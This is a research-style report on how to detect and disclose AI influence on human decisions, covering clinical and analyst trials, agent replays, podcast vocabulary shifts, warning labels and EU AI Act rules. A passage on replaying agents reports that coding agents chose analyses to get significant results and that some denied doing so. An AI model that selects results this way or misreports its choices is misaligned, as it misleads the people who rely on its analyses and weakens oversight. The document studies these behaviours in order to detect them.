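Anchoring could produce much the same pattern. If every doctor moved part of the way from her own plan towards the recommendation without judging its quality, doctors who started next to a good recommendation would end up choosing it, and doctors who started far from a poor one would end up choosing a treatment next to it. In these six cases, stopping next to a poor recommendation would have been lucky, because the adjacent treatments were far more likely to be top-rated than those further away.

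The two explanations predict different results for worse advice. If doctors reconsider the patient, they should still choose well when the recommendation is far from a good treatment. If they only move part of the way towards the recommendation, a bad one would pull them towards a worse treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues can't tell which happened, because they did not record what each doctor would have done for the same patient without advice. They also decided on this part of the analysis after collecting the data.

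After each case, doctors could tick any of eight ways in which the AI had influenced them. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. These reports were consistent with their behavior, unlike the analysts' explanations, which rarely mentioned the agent. But the two groups were questioned differently, so this contrast doesn't show that doctors know themselves better than analysts do. The doctors chose from a list of possible influences just after the decision, while the analysts had to justify their choices and could do that without mentioning the agent. Similarly, people left AI out of an empty author box but credited it when it appeared on a list.

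### What each trial could detect

The coin flips let the analyst trial compare people who received opposite advice. The sepsis trial can't, because everyone who saw a single recommendation for Margaret Kim saw the same one. It compares advice with no advice, and some doctors may have changed their plans only because seeing any suggestion made them pause.

But the analyst trial sorted each decision into one of two options, so it was unlikely to detect the kind of adaptation the doctors showed. An analyst who listened to the case for hectares, stayed with dollars and became more cautious about her result would count as not having followed the agent. The sepsis trial could detect smaller changes because it offered many treatments, and the specialists' ratings showed whether a change was likely to help. However, those ratings are opinions about patients described on paper, and most of the doctors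 were academics who had agreed to take part in a study of AI. Researchers could combine the two designs by randomly varying which treatment the AI recommends for the same patient.

A hospital that counted only exact matches would find that doctors followed the single recommendation about a quarter of the time and might conclude that they mostly ignored it. If Margaret Kim's doctor chose the conditional plan, a note in her chart that the doctor had not followed the AI's recommendation would be true, even if the doctor would have chosen something else without seeing it.

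## Measuring influence that people do not report

To find out whether AI advice changed a decision, researchers would need to know what the person would have decided without it or with different advice, which nobody can observe. Each method of measuring influence without asking people therefore substitutes something observable, such as the person's own earlier answer, the decisions of people who received other advice, or the choices an agent makes when it works alone.

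### Comparing people's answers before and after advice

Most experiments on AI advice use a person's answer before the advice as a baseline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them recorded answers both before and after the advice. This design shows which people changed their answers, but not whether the advice changed them. An analyst who chose dollars, heard the case for hectares and switched might have reconsidered anyway.

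The design misses influence that leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who hesitantly picks hectares and becomes sure once the agent agrees gives the same answer as before, but she may now dismiss a colleague's objection. The design also needs an initial answer for comparison, which people at work often don't have.

The experiments in the review measured whether people followed the AI when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. This measure only works for questions that have a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices and ethical judgments have no such benchmark for telling when someone has relied on AI too much.

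### What a coin flip can show

If a coin flip decides which option an agent leans toward, researchers can measure the agent's influence without first asking people for their own answers. In the analyst trial, which used this method, people chose the option the agent leaned toward on 86% of the analytical decisions. The agent's lean did not change all of those decisions, because some people would have chosen the same option whatever the agent said.

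Suppose first that nobody reacts against the agent. Let m be the share of decisions that would follow the lean whichever way it pointed. The remaining decisions would come out the same under either lean, and a fair coin matches half of them by luck:

share matching the lean = m + (1 − m) / 2 = 0.86

m = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

Out of 100 decisions, 72 depended on the lean and 28 did not. Of those 28, 14 matched the lean by chance, so 86 decisions matched it in total. Of those 86, 72 (about 84%) would have gone the other way if the coin had.

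If a few analysts dislike the agent's tone and choose whatever it argues against, more of the other decisions must have followed the lean for 86% to match it. With 5 contrary decisions in 100, 77 must have followed the lean because of its influence. In the extreme case, nobody had a fixed preference, and the lean influenced all 100 decisions, with 86 following it and 14 going against it. Without the assumption that no one reacts against the lean, the share of decisions it drew to its own side is between 72% and 86%.

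The true share is probably near the bottom of that range. A contrary person would abandon a position when the agent agreed with it, but analysts who had already taken a side rarely did so.

The 72% compares each lean with the opposite lean, not with having no AI. An analyst who follows whatever the agent argues might have chosen hectares on her own, so if the coin lands on hectares, the agent doesn't change her decision. The coin has an even chance of matching what such analysts would have chosen alone, so the agent changes about half of the 72 decisions, or 36 in 100, compared with no AI.

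This second figure also assumes that the 28 fixed decisions would have been the same without AI, which may not be true. An agent could make hectares look natural by plotting them in its first chart, whichever side it later argued for, and the coin flips would not detect that influence.

An ordinary agent does not pick which option to favor by coip flip, so its effect depends on how often it favors something other than what people would have chosen. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose hectares on their own, and 72% follow the agent whichever option it favors. An agent that always favors hectares would change about 7 decisions in 100, and one that always favors dollars would change about 65, even though the analysts would be equally easy to influence in both cases.

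The calculation can't identify which decisions the lean changed, because all 86 matching decisions look alike, including the 14 that matched by luck. The 84% is an average over four kinds of decision, so it may be too high for an analyst with firm views about crop yields and too low for one who had never thought about weighting farms.

Researchers can also randomize only the choices they thought of in advance. If an agent dropped some unusual farms while cleaning the data, the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues would not have measured the effect.

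### Matching texts and reading logs

Text can reveal influence that can't be detected from a choice between two options. Analysts' near-copies of the agent's wording were good evidence of where the words came from, but weaker evidence of why they made the decision. An analyst might have chosen hectares before the conversation and borrowed the agent's argument for it afterwards.

Text matching misses people who restate the agent's argument in their own words. It also misses influence by omission. If an analyst never considered yield per dollar because nobody mentioned it, her report contains no borrowed sentence to match. Text matching can also give false positives when the argument is a standard one. A fair test would first count how often people give the same argument when no AI has offered it to them.

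Saved conversations can show whether the agent proposed a choice before the user mentioned it, and whether the user asked about alternatives. Companies can study these conversations on a large scale. Anthropic based its estimate of who makes the decisions in coding work on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, using a method meant to protect users' privacy.

A log shows who first wrote a decision down, but that person isn't always the one who caused it. A user who types "use yield per hectare" may have believed in that measure for ten years, or may have picked it up from another chatbot that morning. The log records it as the user's decision in both cases. Logs are more useful for finding decisions that nobody discussed, since the user probably never considered a choice that appears only in the agent's code.

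### Running the agent again

Researchers can rerun an AI agent on the same decision with the same instructions and data, but they can't do this with people, who remember deciding the first time. If the agent chooses hectares as the unit of area in 46 of 50 runs, it strongly favors them, and a user who also chose hectares may have got the idea from the agent.

One rerun is not enough, because agents don't always make the same choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cites tests in which agents' analytical decisions varied substantially between runs on the same data. Even with 50 runs, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points either way.

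In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) developed a more elaborate form of replay to test whether an agent chose an analysis because it gave a striking result. They gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding." The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test chosen in advance would find one only about 5% of the time.

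Their procedure works like this:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and reports a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Suppose it is 0.03.
2. The researchers run the agent's finished code on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets by whether they also give 0.03 or less.
3. They restart the agent on subsets of both kinds, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
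4. They divide the rate on the favorable subsets by the overall rate, and multiply the p-value by the answer.

If the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favorable subsets but only 30% overall, the ratio is 2 and the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the subset is favorable, the ratio is 1 and the p-value does not change.

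Replaying an agent is more reliable than asking it how it chose. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna took explicit steps to limit its search, yet chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents denied selecting results even though the replays showed that they had. So an organization that asks an agent to explain its choices could get an account that sounds sincere but is wrong, much as it could from a person.

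The method still relies on the agent to describe accurately which analysis it ran, though not why it chose that analysis. It also assumes that the agent's choices stabilize as the amount of data grows, and that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. The last assumption rules out a lot of ordinary work, in which a user reads a result and then asks for a change. Replaying that conversation would require simulating the user as well, because the user's messages depend on the agent's earlier replies.

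Researchers who compare only numerical estimates between runs can miss a change in the written conclusions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* describes a test in which the prompt told agents to pick, from several defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. One agent's estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions nearly always supported the hypothesis. Different agents also changed different modeling choices in response to the prompt, with almost no correlation between them (-0.06), so researchers can learn little about one company's agent by replaying another's.

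Replays can show that the agent nearly always favors hectares, but not whether this influenced anyone. To estimate that influence, researchers would have to combine the replays with something like the coin flips.

### Advice to customers of a German bank

The participants in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) were real customers who walked into two branches of a large German savings bank in the autumn of 2021. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to strangers, which pay well unless the borrower defaults.

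The AI was a neural network trained on more than a million past loans. It predicted defaults and gave no arguments, so it had little in common with a chatbot. In the study, 27 bankers first assessed the loans themselves, then saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final recommendations, which matched the AI's recommendation 70% of the time.

Each customer looked at ten loans and decided whether to put €100 from the researchers into each one. They then received advice and decided again. Some customers, chosen by lottery, were paid according to how one of their decisions turned out. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker with no mention of the AI. The last two groups received the same recommendations. The results cover 130 customers.

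Participants could only invest or not invest, so Yang and colleagues counted how often the final decision matched the advice instead of calculating a weight of advice, which requires answers that can move partway. Agreement within a single group is weak evidence of influence, but random assignment made the groups roughly alike, so a difference in agreement between them should mostly reflect the source of the advice.

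On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave the same advice, customers followed the banker working with the AI 79.2% of the time and the AI alone 68.3% of the time. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first answers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Based on the published standard error, the gap is between about 6 and 25 points.

This is the effect of adding a banker, not of the AI. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how many customers would have changed their minds without any. The advisor descriptions also differed between groups. Customers with AI advice learned how accurate the AI was, while those who heard only about a banker learned that the banker was experienced and earned money for good advice. A later online experiment with more closely matched descriptions had similar results.

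The banker's involvement did not make the recommendations detectably more accurate. Yang and colleagues think it made customers more comfortable with a risky decision, and the effect was indeed larger for riskier loans. Following the advice generally helped customers because it was right about seven of the ten loans, but the added comfort would presumably have made bad advice more persuasive too.

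Customers who thought the advice came only from a banker followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. The first group could not have reported the AI's influence, however good their memories were. The bankers had moved their ratings towards the AI's after seeing them, so some of the AI's judgment reached these customers under a banker's name. The researchers could see this only because they had recorded what the bankers thought before they saw the AI's ratings.

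### AI-favored words in human speech

A bank can run an experiment on 130 customers, but researchers can't randomly assign a whole country to go without ChatGPT. To look for influence on that scale, they have tracked the use of words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did.

Written text can't show whether people picked up words from AI or pasted in passages that an AI wrote. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words favored by GPT-4.1 became more common in news writing, while matched comparison words did not, but either could explain the increase. Unscripted speech largely rules out pasting.

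*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared about 22 million words of conversational podcasts on science and technology from before and after 2022. Twenty AI-favored words became about 23% more common on average. Use of their synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

The individual words did not all follow the average. Only five of the twenty rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, although AI often uses those words too. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about three uses per million words to about four, which could be chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already moving that way.

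In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to separate ChatGPT's effect on speech from other changes in word use. Their collection, which they have since extended to April 2026, covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each AI-favored word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids and whose combined use had followed the same trend as that word before ChatGPT's release. The mix estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

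Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its synthetic control predicted. In education and business podcasts it was up by about 30%, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly. This order is consistent with AI being the cause, since people who talk about technology probably read ChatGPT's prose first.

Then the trend reversed. By the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology, and 35% below in a general sample of podcasts. The word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have avoided it. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, remained elevated.

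### Why watching trends is not enough

Many things besides AI change how people talk. In the same podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021, and "prompt" rose after 2022 because people had started writing prompts. A word like "delve" has no obvious link to an event or a technology, which is one reason to suspect ChatGPT's influence. But podcast guests and topics also change, and a run of academic guests would raise the count of academic words.

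Language models learn from human writing, so ChatGPT might instead have favored words that were already coming into fashion. Yakura and colleagues tested this by treating each of 28 earlier months as if it were ChatGPT's release date. The words it favors did not take off after any of these dates. This makes it unlikely that they were already on the rise, but it doesn't rule out some other change that began around the time of ChatGPT's actual release.

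AI can also change how often people use the comparison words. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes rarer, and comparing the two exaggerates the rise of "delve". Yakura and colleagues left out the closest synonyms for this reason, but they accept that ChatGPT may have affected some of the remaining words. The later decline of "delve" is also hard to interpret. People may be avoiding the word because chatbots use it, which is also an AI influence, so the 2026 figures alone can't show that the influence has faded.

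Yakura and colleagues therefore added an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, and the researchers randomly chose which of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", it used. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative.

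When participants had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. If the chatbot was equally likely to use either word, the calculation from the analyst trial implies that 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 26% of the choices depended on which one it had used. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

This is a clear case of influence without awareness, but a fairly harmless one, since people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree and it doesn't matter whether someone says "mug". Neither the experiment nor the podcast result would be very convincing alone. The experiment lasted one session, so it shows that a chatbot can change people's words for a few minutes, while the podcasts suggest a change that lasted for months.

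AI's influence is harder to detect in people's decisions than in their choice of words. Few people said "delve" before 2022, so a rise in its use stands out. Agronomists have argued for yield per hectare for generations, so one who does so because of an AI's advice would not stand out. If a bank approves more loans in the year after it buys an AI tool, the cause may be the tool or a fall in interest rates. The bank could learn much more by introducing the tool to its branches in a random order and comparing the branches that have it with those that don't yet.

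### What an organization could measure

Most organizations could use some version of these methods without running a formal trial:

| Measurement | Effort | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent on past cases | Computing time, again after every model update | Needs no new data about staff |
| Ask for a first judgment on a sample of decisions | A few minutes each | Records opinions that people may later drop |
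| Randomly vary which defensible option the agent presents first | Someone must list the options in advance, and hundreds of decisions may be needed | Needs only the order and the final choice |
| Compare reports with saved conversations | Largely automatic, with some checking by hand | Exposes unfinished thoughts and client information |

Rerunning the agent is a sensible first step because it shows which decisions are worth watching. If the agent splits evenly between two methods, it can't steer everyone toward the same one. If it almost always chooses one, the organization can check whether its staff do too. The computing time may still be a problem. In some of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the finished code took to run. They needed only a third to a fifth as many replays after a small pilot showed where replays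 would be most informative.

Randomly varying the order of the options is the only method in the table that estimates the agent's effect on people's decisions without first asking for their views. Staff could know that the order is random without knowing how it came out in their case. Varying the order would be wrong where one option is known to be worse, as with many medical treatments. Order would also probably have a smaller effect than an agent's arguments for one side, and small effects take a lot of data to detect. By a standard calculation, an organization would need about 200 independent decisions to have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference, and about 800 for a 10-point one.

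Turner suggests an easier method for individual analysts: writing standing instructions that tell the agent to state each choice it makes and why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would record choices that otherwise appear only in the code. An organization would still have to check the record against the code occasionally, because agents can be unreliable in reporting their own choices.

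Saved conversations are the most tempting source because many companies already have them, but they are also the most intrusive. An employee may not want her manager to read a question she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. If employees expect managers to read their chats, some will move to private accounts, and the company's logs won't include the AI's influence on them there. Reporting only department totals would reduce that risk and lose little information, because most of these methods can't identify which individual decisions the AI changed.

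## What disclosure changes: experiments and legal duties

Disclosure is a popular remedy for AI influence, but it can mean three things. An AI company can tell users that advice comes from an AI, and it can warn them that the advice may be biased. The person who took the advice can also tell others, such as a client or a court, that AI contributed to the decision. Labels and warnings let users weigh the advice differently. Telling a client comes too late to change how the user weighed the advice, but it lets the client decide how much to rely on the result.

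### Telling users that advice comes from AI

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people resist bad advice once they know an AI wrote it. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a one was worth 50p and reporting a six £3, but only a randomly chosen tenth of participants were paid. Most participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Either another person or GPT-J, a small early language model, had written it. Some readers were told which, while others were told only that there was a 50% chance of each.

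If everyone had been honest, the reports would have averaged about 3.5. Reports from people who read no advice averaged 3.99, so some of them presumably lied. AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.60 among people who did not know its source and 4.62 among people who did. Human advice to lie had about the same effect, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

Participants did learn something new from the label. When the researchers asked people in the unlabeled groups who had written their advice, half guessed correctly, no better than chance. But knowing the source gave participants little reason to reject the advice. Lying paid the same whether a person or an AI recommended it, and some participants may have welcomed the advice as an excuse to lie.

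The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the label. The 95% interval for the label's effect runs from a drop of 0.25 to a rise of 0.29, so the label could have removed up to 40% of the increase that the AI's advice caused. The researchers disclosed who wrote the advice, but not that the human advisors had a financial reason to write it. They had promised these advisors £3 if a reader reported a six and forbidden them to mention the payment. A participant who knew about the £3 would have had a much better reason to be suspicious than one who knew only that the advisor was human.

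Labels also made little difference to how persuasive political arguments were. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

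A label can matter when people think AI is especially good or bad at a task, as in the slider experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. But even in those experiments, people couldn't tell from the label whether a particular piece of advice was right.

### Warning users about bias

A warning gives users a more specific reason for doubt. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life, such as excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as reasonable and justified.

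A banner stayed above the chat throughout. For some participants it read "This chatbot is AI, not human." For others it warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third version added that this could harm people's relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot, said whether they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. These are the differences from the control group, in standard deviations:

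| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label only | Within 0.08 of zero | Within 0.08 of zero | -0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | -0.18 | -0.15 | -0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning about agreement and harm | -0.16 | -0.11 | -0.09 | -0.01 |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, perhaps because most participants already assumed they were talking to an AI. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict.

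The paper's title overstates the contrast between perception and influence. The effects on perception were small too, and the intervals for belief in being right extend to about -0.2, so the warnings could have reduced that belief as much as they reduced trust. The results for this belief don't exclude an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest that would interest them. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the longest warning, because the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

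Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and neither warning changed that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that the flattery affects them. A simpler possibility is that the warning discredited the chatbot's agreement but not its arguments. Someone who excluded a friend from a party may learn that the chatbot agrees with everybody and still find its reasons for excluding the friend convincing. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, possibly for the same reason.

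Warnings help in some settings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Martel and Rand showing that fact-checkers' labels made people less likely to believe and share false content, even if they distrusted fact-checkers. Such a label usually applies to one claim, whereas a banner over a whole conversation doesn't show which sentences are flattery or what a less flattering advisor would have said.

A warning about AI advice could be more specific, like a fact-checker's label. For example, an agent that recommends yield per hectare could add that it nearly always does so, and that a competent analyst might prefer yield per dollar. The experiments here did not test such a warning. The company would also need to know the agent's tendency, which it could estimate by running the agent many times.

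Warnings might also reduce influence over time by reducing use. Participants who saw either warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. If they did use it less, they would have fewer flattering conversations, though each one might influence them as much as before. But the experiment covered only one conversation, so it didn't measure whether they followed through.

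### Telling others that AI contributed

People cannot disclose influence they are unaware of. Suppose a client asks an analyst whether an AI agent affected her choice of yield per hectare. If she never noticed the agent's effect, or now remembers its argument as her own, she will honestly answer no. Compulsory disclosure wouldn't change her answer, though it could change the answer of someone who remembers the agent's part but didn't think it worth mentioning.

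People who do remember may have good reasons to keep quiet. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people in several roles, including supervisors, professors and analysts. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. This penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and it was larger when someone else exposed the AI use.

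The larger penalty for exposure gives people a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. Suppose a client's trust in an analyst would fall by 10 points if she disclosed and by 20 if she were exposed. If she cares only about trust, she does better on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For an argument that she heard from an agent and restated in her own words, the chance is probably much lower. A rule that relies on candor will therefore penalize the most candid people, unless readers stop treating disclosure as a bad sign or someone checks for undisclosed AI influence.

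Clients may reasonably trust disclosed AI work less, since they may suspect that the analyst did less of the thinking. But in Anthropic's trial, serious flaws were much rarer in work by analysts who used the agent than in work by those who had chosen not to. A client who learned only that an analyst had used AI could easily misjudge the quality of the work.

A disclosure such as "AI was used in preparing this report" also becomes less informative as more people use AI. If every analyst includes that sentence, a client can't tell from it whether the author used AI to fix some code or let AI choose the measure of productivity.

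### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its main transparency duties are in Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Some duties apply to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, which use the systems professionally.

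| Who must act | Duty under Article 50 | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | This is already obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the input |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorization | Inform the people exposed to it | Some law enforcement uses |
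| Deployer that publishes deepfakes, or AI text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, human review combined with editorial responsibility |

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI covers chatbots and coding agents. People must be told by their first interaction, so a notice in the terms of use isn't enough. One purpose is to help people avoid relying too much on AI. The warning-label experiment gives some reason to doubt that a plain label will do this, though labels may still protect people from impersonation and fraud.

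The European Commission lists text autocomplete among the systems outside this duty, even though it affects writers' opinions. The duty also doesn't cover people who receive AI advice through someone else. The German bank's customers, for example, talked to a banker who had seen the AI's ratings. The guidelines would count this as human interaction, so Article 50 would not require the AI's provider to make sure the customers knew about the AI.

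The duty to mark output has only just taken full effect. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to give providers until December 2, 2026 to comply for systems that were already on the market before August 2. But a mark can show only where text or an image came from, and it is lost when an analyst reads an argument in a chat window and later explains it to her client in her own words.

The duty to label published text would rarely apply to an analyst's report. The guidelines exclude texts that circulate only within an organization and, as another example, a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance. The duty would cover a report on a listed company's website that contains information for investors if AI had generated or altered the text. But the company would not have to label the report if qualified people had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility.

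Reviewers must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar of an article that another AI has checked doesn't count as review. The exception lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the human has approved the text. These rules give readers someone to hold responsible, but they don't show how AI influenced the content. A reviewer could confirm every fact in the Greenfields report without asking why it measured yield per hectare.

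Under a different duty, in Article 26, deployers of certain high-risk systems must tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. The July amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems, including the requirement for human oversight in Article 14. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to those in certain regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the whole Act should be in effect by then.

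### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans some AI systems altogether, whatever their providers disclose. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behavior, or has that objective, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
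- It causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

This ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The July amendments also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and have little to do with advice.

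Article 5 would probably not cover an ordinary agent that argued for yield per hectare, even if the analyst never noticed its effect. An argument that she can read and dispute isn't subliminal just because she later underestimates its influence. An agent that always argues for yield per hectare may also not be purposefully manipulative. And choosing one defensible measure over another would rarely cause significant harm.

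The agents with a hidden aim in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues come closer to breaking the rule. A company that used such an agent to sell ruinous financial products could well break it. A regulator might still struggle to show that a particular customer would have decided differently without the agent, but experiments that randomly assign agents to customers could show that the agent changes customers' decisions in general.

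### A court rule and a journal rule

Courts and journals have their own disclosure rules. Under the Federal Court of Canada's notice on AI, as updated in May 2024, parties must declare any AI-generated content in the first paragraph of a document they prepare for litigation and file with the court. They don't have to declare the use of AI if it only suggested changes to a text that a person had written, and the person then decided which changes to make.

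Under rules the journal *Nature* announced in January 2023, researchers who use large language models should document that use in the methods or acknowledgments section. They cannot list a model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and an AI tool cannot be.

The difference matters for someone who takes an argument from AI and puts it in her own words. Applied to the same analyst, the rules would work roughly like this:

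| Rule | She pastes in the agent's paragraph | She restates the agent's argument | She never noticed the agent's effect on her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, published text | Must disclose if the text informs the public and nobody has properly reviewed it | Probably no duty | No duty to report the effect |
| Federal Court of Canada | Must declare it | Probably no duty | No duty to report the effect |
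| *Nature* | Must document that she used AI | Must document that she used AI | Must document that she used AI, but not the effect |

The Canadian rule helps courts decide which filings to check for invented cases, because a lawyer usually knows whether AI generated a passage and can say so. But it exempts the help most likely to change what a lawyer argues. An AI that reads a draft and recommends dropping the second argument may affect the case more than one that writes the introduction.

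People can comply with *Nature*'s rule even if they don't know how AI influenced them. A researcher who can't tell whether an agent changed her choice of method probably still knows that she used one. The rule is less reliable for AI tools that people hardly notice, such as autocomplete. As with any general notice, readers also can't tell from the disclosure which decisions AI affected.

### Records that do not depend on memory

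AI tools could keep a better record than their users can by logging each important choice, who raised it first, and whether the user asked about alternatives. A client could use the log to decide which choices to question, but it wouldn't show what the user would have chosen alone.

An analyst could attach this list to her report instead of the whole conversation. Her employer could store the conversation and open it only if someone disputed the decision, which would protect her privacy better than routine monitoring. But she may be more likely to use an AI outside the employer's system if disclosure loses her the client's trust.

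People can also write down their own view before consulting AI, which would guard against false memories like those in the busing experiment. A note such as "yield per hectare, but I'm not sure" would be enough for many decisions, and recording the uncertainty would help show whether the agent later made the analyst more confident. But the method works only for choices people foresee, and it may make them defend a hasty first answer.

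With both records, a tool could show users afterward what may have influenced their judgment. For example, it might show an analyst that she first preferred yield per dollar, that the agent then argued for hectares, and that she switched without asking about the disadvantages. This is more specific than a notice that the agent was biased.

Debriefings did not reverse the influence in the autocomplete experiments, and showing people this record may not either. But the record can be useful even if an analyst doesn't change her mind. If she sees that the agent brought up hectares, reads the best case for dollars and still prefers hectares, she has examined the choice in a way she hadn't before. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems include several perspectives in their answers or, before offering support, ask questions that help users reason.

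An analyst can also protect her client without knowing where her ideas came from. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. If the Greenfields report gave the estimate for both yield per hectare and yield per dollar, the board could see whether its decision depended on the measure, even if the analyst wrongly believed that choosing hectares was her own idea.

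## Whether a human reviewer remains an independent check

Disclosure leaves clients and readers to decide how far to trust work that AI has influenced. Human oversight instead relies on a reviewer to catch the AI's errors before they affect a decision. This works only if the reviewer can form a separate judgment, notice errors and overrule the system.

Suppose an AI system gets 10 of 100 loan applications wrong. One reviewer notices and corrects eight of the errors, so two remain. Another reviewer reads the AI's assessments first and is convinced by eight of the ten wrong ones, so eight remain. Both reviewers have the same power to overrule the system, but the second adds little protection.

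### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
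- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

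These duties do not apply yet, because the July amendments postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments came into force six days before the first duties were due to apply, according to the National Law Review.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament notes that the EU's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without more detailed standards, it is hard to say what would satisfy Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined what counts as "effective" oversight, or what counts as an overseer recognizing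 automation bias.

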